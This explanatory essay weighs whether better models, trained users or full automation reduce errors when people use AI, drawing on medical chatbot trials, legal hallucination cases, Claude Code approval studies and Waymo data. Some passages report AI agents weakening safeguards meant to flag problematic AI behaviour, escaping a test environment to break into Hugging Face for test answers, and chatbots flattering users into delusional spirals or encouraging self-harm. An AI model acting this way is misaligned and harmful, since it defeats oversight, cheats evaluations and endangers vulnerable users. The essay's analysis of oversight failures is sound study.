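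These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. A researcher who had seen them monitor training runs well might reasonably have trusted them to write that code.

Progress can even make failures harder to predict for a while. In October 2025, the best agent failed 97.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, so predicting failure for every project would almost always have been right. Claude Fable 5.2 fails 58.7% of them, so predicting failure for every project would often be wrong, and predicting success would be wrong even more often.

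Supporters of better models can answer that this problem lasts only while models are partly reliable. As success rates approach 100%, people who assume success will usually be right. Until then, managers can use figures like OpenAI's to decide which work to give the agents and which to keep for people. This is a good answer for a company that can sort its tasks in advance. It is less useful to the person with the headache, who is asking the chatbot because they don't know what kind of case theirs is.

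### Rarer errors and less checking

People who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, as the operator in Tempe did. But complacency can offset the improvement only up to a limit, because people cannot miss more errors than the machine makes. If a chatbot errs in 5% of 10,000 cases and its users miss half of the errors, they miss 250. If a new model errs in 2% of those cases, its users will miss at most 200, even if they check nothing.

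The calculation is less comforting where people check well. If nurses catch 90% of the first model's errors, only 50 get past them. Should they stop checking once the new model arrives, all 200 of its errors will reach patients, which is four times as many as before. The new model would have to err in fewer than 0.5% of cases to guarantee an improvement. (These rates are made up too.)

In general, a better model is certain to help only if its error rate is lower than the previous rate of errors that the old model made and people failed to catch. The argument for improving the model is therefore strongest for people at home, who could never catch many medical errors. It is weaker in a hospital with experienced staff, and the hospital needs to find out how much they still check the model's output after the upgrade.

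### Riskier work

Operators tend to give a better model more to do. If a symptom chatbot's error rate halves, its operator may let it cancel appointments or tell people they don't need a doctor. If the average error then does three times as much harm, total harm rises by half.

OpenAI shows signs of this. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, reached $2,400 in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Some of the increase may reflect more expensive models. The company's agents also work on sensitive systems, and in an October incident report OpenAI said two of them had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

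Greater ability can also make a single failure worse. In July, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. A less able model might also have tried to get the answers, but it would have been less likely to succeed.

One reply is that operators don't have to give a better model riskier work. Another is that they may be right to do so, because the model should be compared with whoever would otherwise have done the job. A chatbot that advises people who cannot get an appointment may do some harm and still leave them better off. Both replies are reasonable, but they shift attention from the model to the operator that decides how to use it. If the operator offsets each gain in reliability by taking more risk, any remedy has to address the operator's decisions as well as the model.

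### Simulated cases and real patients

Microsoft's study also leaves out most of what makes people unpredictable. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it was a simulation and did not establish what happens to patients. The simulation draws on cases that doctors had already investigated and written up, so it doesn't include patients who forget when the pain started, play down their drinking or close the chat window halfway through the questions. If MAI-DxO orders a scan, it gets a result, whereas a chatbot can only tell someone at home to get one, and may fail to persuade them to go even if it has correctly diagnosed a bleed.

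A supporter of the study can reply that it tests a necessary ability, since a system that doesn't know what to ask will do no better with a frightened patient than with a written case. Nothing in principle prevents models from learning to handle forgetful or evasive people. Microsoft has arranged to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Even a good result there would leave some doubt about home use, because hospital staff can examine patients, order a scan and notice if they leave.

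### What the view predicts

If better models can reduce the risk from unpredictable human behaviour as well as from their own, newer models should close the gap between how well a model does alone and how well people do with its help. Bean and colleagues found that this gap was wide with models from 2024.

Suppose an old model chooses the right level of care in 80% of cases when tested alone, and its users do so in 50%. A new model scores 95% alone. If its users reach 90%, the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 5, and the new model is much better at dealing with people. If they reach only 65%, fewer people come to harm, but the gap is still 30 points. The first part of the argument would then be right, because fewer machine errors reduced harm, but the second part would be wrong. If users stay at 50%, the new model has not helped them.

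A fair test would randomly assign similar people to the old model or the new one, with the same interface and scenarios. Comparing last year's product with this year's would not isolate the model's effect, because operators often change the interface along with the model, as OpenAI did when it let users draw on their health records in any conversation.

The gap between how the model scores alone and how people score with its help would also close if everyone did exactly what the chatbot told them, but they would then repeat every one of its errors. Researchers would therefore need to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong to see whether users ever overrule it.

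## The view that people should be trained better or taken out of the loop

Those who would start with the people instead of the model also care whether users ever overrule a wrong machine. They agree that people often miss machine errors but disagree about what to do. Some want to train people to use the machine properly, warn them about its faults and hold them responsible for checking its work. Others think people will never check well, and would let the machine act alone wherever it does better.

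Training has an obvious appeal. If the woman who asked whether stress can cause headaches had known to describe how the pain began, even a mediocre chatbot might have told her to go to hospital. The lesson would take a minute, and it would still help her after the operator replaced the model.

### Warnings and training

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether better warnings help people who ask chatbots about their health. They randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group of 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below the chat, much as users of ordinary chatbots do. The other 384 first worked through cards that each described one risk, gave an example of a bad reply and explained what was wrong with it. There were four versions of the cards. Some covered the risks of language models in general and others covered risks to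 health, and two also explained how the models work. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust.

The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. The researchers had also hoped the cards would make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, but average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explaining how the models work had no clear effect on either measure.

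It isn't obvious that confidence should have risen. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. Some loss of confidence may be an improvement for this group, though the test of knowledge had only two questions. It is more worrying that many participants wrote afterwards that they would verify important information but rarely said what they would verify or how.

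The experiment measured what people said about their trust, and nobody had to act on a chatbot's advice. This matters because lower trust can lead people to ignore good advice as well as bad. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 people and gives 900 of them good advice. Its users follow 90% of the good advice and 80% of the bad advice. If a warning lowers both figures by 20 percentage points, 20 fewer people follow bad advice, but 180 more ignore good advice. The warning is worth having only if following bad advice is at least nine times as harmful as ignoring good advice. A useful warning would make people less likely to follow bad advice but no less likely to follow good advice, so people would have to get better at telling the two apart.

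Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which explaining a model's advice made people rely on it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Tutorials and permanent disclaimers can reduce over-reliance, but how well they work varies with the task and the user. Older research on automation bias, much of it in aviation, has also had mixed results. Some training made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction but no better at noticing problems the machine had failed to flag, while other courses did help student pilots notice them. People's predictions about their own behaviour are not much help either. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false instruction to shut down an engine obeyed it, though the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would never do so.

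Even doctors, who know far more about illness than the average chatbot user, can be misled by wrong AI advice after being trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All of them worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored about 73%, against about 85% for the rest. The study had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it did not stop wrong advice from lowering scores considerably.

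### Invented citations and the duty to check

Making people responsible for checking AI output ought to work well with lawyers, who have a professional duty to the court and can look up a citation in minutes. They have also had plenty of warning that language models sometimes hallucinate, inventing court decisions or quotations that look real. In 2023, a New York case made headlines because a brief cited seven decisions that did not exist.

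*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, gives a more recent example. A lower court had penalised a law firm for suing without properly investigating its client's claims, and one of the firm's lawyers filed a brief in the appeal with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. The judges concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief and that the lawyer had not checked it. They fined her $2,500, and would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid when they asked about it. In June 2025 a judge in another case had found that she acted recklessly, but he declined to fine her and said he trusted that she had learned the importance of diligence.

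The Fifth Circuit once considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-written text. It decided that existing rules already required accuracy, and posted a reminder on its website. Other courts have been stricter. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited fake AI-generated cases and neglected several clients. When a federal court asked her for copies of four decisions she had cited, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them.

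Adding more lawyers does not necessarily add more checking. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a single brief with invented authorities. One of them had received the brief at the last minute. Similarly, researchers found that a second crew member did not reduce automation bias among pilots.

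Elrod complained in February 2026 that news stories, courses and pleas from judges had not worked, and that the problem was getting worse. Since then it seems to have eased. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, whose database of court decisions about invented material had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. If he is right, the decline is evidence for fixing the model. But lawyers were also reading about colleagues' fines throughout the year, and the database can't be used to separate the effect of those reports from that of better technology.

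It also cannot show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many briefs AI helped to write or how many invented citations lawyers caught before filing. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, so the duty to check may work most of the time. But the remaining errors may be harder to find. Elrod notes that models now often attribute false quotations to real decisions, so a lawyer who confirms only that the decision exists will miss the false quotations.

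A patient has no equivalent of a law library. She could look up her symptoms elsewhere, but she would need some medical knowledge to judge which source was right.

### Does a human reviewer improve the result?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on human checking. It pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI systems did separately and together. On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For example, if a person is right in 80% of cases, a machine in 90% and the two together in 86%, the combination is more accurate than the person but four points less accurate than the machine.

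The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks where people created something, such as text, tended to show gains. Combinations also tended to gain when the person alone outperformed the machine alone, and to lose when the machine was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the systems are long obsolete. But models have since overtaken people on many more tasks, and if the pattern still holds, adding a human reviewer now makes results worse more often than it did in 2023.

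Coding agents provide newer evidence on a large scale. Anthropic's Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That alone does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% of the commands were safe.

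Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check, in which a separate program judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check did equally well throughout.

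Keeping the human as a backup would have added very little. The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937, but would have interrupted people dozens of times a day.

Anthropic was using these results to justify making the automatic check its default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. According to Anthropic, 62% of real users have at some point bypassed the requests or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

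The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task. They may look harder because plans come up less often, or they may find it easier to judge whether a plan is what they wanted than whether a line of code is dangerous. Experience also seems to change how people supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. This suggests that people can learn where their attention is useful, which is encouraging for training but less so for rules that require a human to approve everything.

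### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She studied industrial plants, where designers replaced operators with automatic controls because they considered people unreliable. Her first irony is that designers are people too, and their mistakes become a major source of trouble for operators. Another is that designers leave operators with whatever they could not work out how to automate, which is an arbitrary collection of tasks that were not chosen to suit people.

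One of these tasks is to watch the automatic system in case it fails. People struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. More fundamentally, if the machine was installed because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check each decision as it is made and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

The operator's other task is to take over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without practice, and an operator who has been watching the plant instead of controlling it needs time to work out what state it is in. Emergencies also tend to be unusual, so they demand more skill than the routine work the machine now does. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

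This means organisations cannot expect training to become cheaper as their machines improve. A warning at the start of the job will not be enough. People would need regular practice with failures, as airline pilots get in simulators, and someone would have to pay for it even though the system almost never fails. A hospital or an airline could do this, but nobody will provide such training for 300 million people who ask a chatbot about their health.

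Bainbridge's argument also suggests that the worst arrangement may be one in which a machine does nearly everything and a person only watches. The operator in Tempe was in that position. Supporters of full automation conclude that designers should automate the remaining tasks and remove the watcher.

### Driverless cars

Road traffic is the best place to test that conclusion, because companies now run large fleets of driverless cars and human drivers provide a clear comparison. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the about 58 that average human drivers would have had in the same places. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

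The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. These are the figures for crashes in which anyone reported an injury:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

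Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Rear-end collisions account for almost half of its remaining injury crashes, and a car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the crashes it must report to the federal road safety regulator by the miles its cars have driven. The human rate comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others.

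The regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to compensate. The adjusted human rate is 3.77 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. The 32% figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities, but without the correction the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

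The company did this analysis itself, though it publishes enough data for others to repeat it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison with a similar result, an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that used insurance claims instead and also found a similar result. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo vehicles had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than people driving new cars with modern safety aids.

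The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the gain over a sober professional is probably smaller. Deaths are too rare to compare separately, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, and its record is weak evidence about safety on snowbound country roads or about other companies' software. Even so, only a very large error would reverse a difference of this size.

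### Who is left when the operator goes

Other people remain part of the system after the driver is removed. A passenger can open a door into the path of a cyclist, and pedestrians still cross wherever they like. Technicians have to keep the sensors working, and somebody has to decide whether the fleet should go out in a storm.

Taking drivers out of the loop shifts much of their judgement to designers, who have to make their choices in advance. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. According to a technical review that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after most minor crashes, but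 a driver who had just felt a person go under the car would probably have known not to move.

Some systems also return the hardest cases to people. If Claude Code's automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission. The user then has to judge the commands that gave the check the most trouble, after a long period without practice. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions before high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its own testers did so poorly at it. Bainbridge described a very similar situation. Companies also usually need a period of human supervision to show that a machine is safe alone, so they usually can't skip the half-automated stage.

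These points are weaker as an objection to Waymo. The people around its cars are still unpredictable, yet the cars injure far fewer of them than human drivers do. A driverless taxi needs little from its passenger beyond a destination. It observes pedestrians directly, so it does not depend on what they choose to tell it, and it controls the steering and brakes itself. Similarly, the automatic check on Claude Code can read the text of the command it has to judge. When a task is this narrow, removing the human supervisor can prevent more failures than it causes. Defenders of the interaction view have to accept that ending an interaction is sometimes the best way to fix it, but they can reasonably add that Waymo had to design the whole service around the missing driver, including where the cars may go.

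Medicine has some tasks of this kind. Software that looks for bleeding on a brain scan, for example, needs the patient only to lie still. The operator of the symptom chatbot has in one sense already taken the supervisor out, because the user deals with it without a clinician. But the operator cannot take out the woman with the headache, because only she knows how quickly the pain came on, and she has to get herself to hospital.

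## Whether human and machine errors compound in use

The woman with the headache can make a mistake when she decides what to tell the chatbot or when she acts on its reply. If she leaves out how quickly the pain came on, the chatbot is more likely to give bad advice, and a muddled reply makes her more likely to misjudge what to do. Errors compound when a mistake on one side makes a mistake on the other more likely or harder to correct. If they don't compound, developers can improve the model while somebody else teaches the users, and the total benefit will be the sum of the two.

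### The Oxford trial

The best evidence comes from a trial that Bean and colleagues ran at the University of Oxford and published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until all three agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each patient's symptoms.

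The researchers randomly assigned the 1,298 participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. For each scenario, participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. Each person worked through at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

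This is how often a relevant condition came up at each stage:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |

According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the control group, which used a search engine, named a relevant condition in 47% of its answers. People using a chatbot did worse, even though the chatbot could name the condition on its own, and they were also less likely to list the most serious possibilities. Every group chose the right level of care about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

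Participants did not seem to notice that the chatbots were not helping. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answers went missing

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when working alone, but only about 69% of the time with participants. Participants often left out information, but part of the drop may instead come from a difference in the questions. The researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, whereas a participant who asked only whether to go to hospital might have received a sensible reply that named no condition.

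When participants failed to identify a relevant condition, the chatbot had named one more than half the time. The chatbots failed to name a relevant condition in about 31% of conversations, but at least 65.5% of participants' answers lacked one. Even if everyone whose chatbot missed the condition also missed it, at least 34% of all answers lacked a relevant condition even though the chatbot had named one.

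It would be unfair to blame the participants for all of these errors. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. To do much better, they would have needed medical knowledge, and people usually consult a symptom chatbot because they lack it.

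Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. The scenario had supplied all these details in writing, but real patients have to notice them for themselves.

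The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first made correct suggestions, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia".

The two participants who sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a brain bleed are a good example of human and machine errors combining. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o directed that participant to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The omission may explain the second reply, but the advice was still wrong because those three symptoms together can also mean meningitis.

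Participants sometimes corrected a model's error instead of adding to it. Llama 3 misread one participant's description of pain from a kidney stone, but the participant steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion. The trial does not report how often this happened, so it cannot show how good people are at catching a chatbot's mistakes.

The researchers differ in emphasis about where the problem lies. Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the trial, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models have the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice out of them. Andrew Bean argues in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that users should not have to ask the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

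### Could cheaper tests have predicted this?

Developers would prefer to find such failures without recruiting a thousand people. Bean and colleagues tried two common substitutes. For the first, they gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. The models nearly always scored higher on these questions than participants using them scored on the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Exam scores were also largely unrelated to which scenarios participants found hard.

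The other substitute was a simulated user, a language model told to play a human user. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both better than real people did. Its results were also much more uniform. For level of care, 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario produced either ten right answers out of ten or none. The simulated scores predicted real people's choices of care only weakly, and did not predict at all which conditions they would name.

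The simulation still shows that conversation alone does not explain why people did so badly. GPT-4o described symptoms in conversation with the same three chatbots, as the participants did, but it found a relevant condition far more often. It may have described the symptoms more fully, or used medical knowledge that the researchers had told it not to use.

### Newer models and real patients

The trial ran from August to October 2024 and used models that newer ones have long since surpassed. The participants were also acting, and were paid £2.25 each. A frightened person with a real headache might try harder than an actor, or might be too distressed to describe it properly. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

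Current models probably lose less during the conversation. According to The Star, OpenAI says its recent ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical benchmarks start after somebody has turned the patient's worry into a tidy case. It tests whether newer models ask the key questions before advising when patients describe their concerns vaguely, play them down or misinterpret them. The study has no human participants, so it cannot measure what people do with the advice.

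In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's medical chatbot AMIE took histories from patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. Its lists of possible diagnoses and its management plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although it could not see the patients' records. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, but corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

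This study is good evidence that sick people can give a capable chatbot most of the information it needs. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do with the chatbot's advice at home, because every patient had doctors nearby.

Xi (2026), in the medical research digest 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of patients who used an AI platform to assess their own symptoms. The platform reduced their uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. The researchers looked at the care patients received as well as what they intended to do, which is an advantage over a trial with actors. A dedicated symptom platform may work quite differently from a general chatbot, so the result does not contradict the Oxford one.

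People with medical training can diagnose much more accurately with a language model's help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly gave half of 68 students access to a language model. Those students put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for the others. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of those without it did.

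*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three trials with qualified doctors, which had less dramatic results. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2025 trial, it improved their decisions about patient care but made them slower. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

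Together, these studies suggest that the losses in the Oxford trial were not inevitable. The students could judge the model's suggestions, while members of the public mostly could not. But none of the studies repeats the trial with untrained people and a current general-purpose chatbot, even though hundreds of millions of untrained people now use such chatbots.

### Friction in ordinary conversations

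Medical scenarios are a small part of chatbot use. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 25 April and 9 May 2026. They found friction, defined as anything that impedes or slows a user's progress towards a goal, in 49.7% of conversations.

| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction |
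|---|---|
| The user, nearly always through a vague request | 19.4% |
| The model, mostly because of limited abilities or hallucination | 38.6% |
| A vague request that the model then misread | 42.0% |

A vague request is usually called underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information needed to answer it well. About 21% of all conversations combine underspecification with misreading. If the classification is right, compounding errors are the most common source of trouble in everyday use.

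There are reasons for caution about that classification. An AI model did the labelling, and the researchers could not check the labels against the conversations because Anthropic released only grouped results to protect users' privacy. They had tested the labelling instructions on ten conversations per category from public chat logs. The labels matched human judgement 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until the labels matched every time. Perfect agreement on the conversations used for the revisions is not strong evidence that the labels are accurate for the other quarter of a million. The data also come from one company's chatbot and leave out its coding agents.

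Such labels cannot establish cause either. To find out whether a vague request caused a misreading, someone would have to submit a clearer version of the same request and see whether the misreading recurs.

Friction is also different from harm. When Claude misunderstands a request for a logo and the user explains it again, there is friction, but nobody is worse off. Serious harm can occur without any friction. The woman who misjudged an accurate reply about her headache and went to bed would have had a smooth conversation. Many of the Oxford failures would probably look smooth too, since participants often ignored a correct suggestion without objecting.

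Users were fairly good at fixing the problems they did notice. In 78.7% of conversations with friction, they tried to resolve it, for example by supplying missing material or correcting the model. Challenging the model's reasoning was productive in 81.5% of cases, and correcting its factual errors in 76.8%. Rewording the request worked less well. People also copied Claude's output unchanged in 13% of the most critical tasks, compared with 21% of the least critical.

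This is evidence against the idea that errors always build on one another. But the analysis does not record when people close the chat, so it may miss some of those who gave up. And people can correct a factual error only if they recognise it, which is easier for a programmer whose code won't run than for a patient reading about headaches.

### Beliefs that grow over time

Human and machine errors can compound over weeks as well as within a single exchange or short conversation. Someone tells a chatbot about a mistaken belief, the chatbot agrees, the person becomes more certain and returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot agrees with that too. Researchers call this a delusional spiral when the beliefs lose touch with reality. The chatbot contributes through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users. Training on users' approval can encourage this tendency.

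In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. These allegations do not establish what a chatbot caused. Researchers have since obtained chat logs from people who say chatbots harmed them, so they can examine such claims more carefully.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 such users. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 37.5% the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in its next three messages. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed them to help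 in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

These users are not typical. Many came from a support group for people who felt that AI had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as the default model in ChatGPT. The study can therefore show what happens in severe cases but not how common they are.

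It also leaves open whether the chatbots influenced the users at all. People have long built radio and television into their delusions, and some psychiatrists suspect that the same people would have become ill whatever the chatbot replied. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this on almost the same set of messages. They modelled the chance that each message endorses a delusion as follows:

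log-odds of a delusional message = *a* + *b*₁*z*₁ + *b*₂*z*₂

Here *a* is the speaker's starting level, *z*₁ is the lingering influence of the speaker's own delusional messages, and *z*₂ is the lingering influence of the other party's. The *b* terms measure how strongly each influence acts. Each new delusional message raises the matching *z*, which then decays exponentially from turn to turn. Influence accumulates if new delusional messages arrive faster than the effect of earlier ones fades.

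| Influence | Immediate strength (*b*) | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The last column is in log-odds, so an average of 1.09 roughly triples the odds of another delusional message, while 0.38 raises them by almost half. Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer, and its tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier messages lasted longest.

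When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on users from the model, it fitted the conversations much worse. The chatbot's earlier messages therefore help predict what a user will write next, even after allowing for the user's own earlier messages. This does not prove that the chatbot changed what users wrote, because a move to a mystical topic, for example, could make both parties' messages more delusional. The AI that labelled each message also saw the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. An experiment could settle the question, but trying to induce delusions in people would be unethical.

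Researchers can run that experiment on simulated people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs exactly by the rules of probability but do not suspect the chatbot of flattery. Some of them still spiral into false beliefs. To see why, suppose a user thinks an idea is as likely to be true as false, and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. After five separate agreements, she will put the odds at 32 to 1, or about 97%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies gave her no evidence that the idea was true.

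The user in this example reasons well and is mistaken only about how the chatbot works, so spirals do not require a user who is already ill or irrational. In the simulation, a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's belief, could also cause spirals. A false belief that grows during a conversation is therefore not by itself proof of a feedback loop.

Users can also talk models out of correct medical answers. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) examines models' written reasoning when users push back against such answers. When the models spent little of their reasoning re-examining their own answers, they gave in less than 2% of the time. When they spent more than 40% of it that way, they gave in about 77% of the time. They seldom re-examined their answers that much, and doing so may accompany giving in rather than cause it. But a patient who insists that her headache is only stress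 could occasionally persuade a chatbot to drop good advice, and then take its agreement as confirmation.

### What OpenAI has said about long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of a model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. The company also accepted that if a user feels invincible after two nights without sleep, ChatGPT could subtly reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

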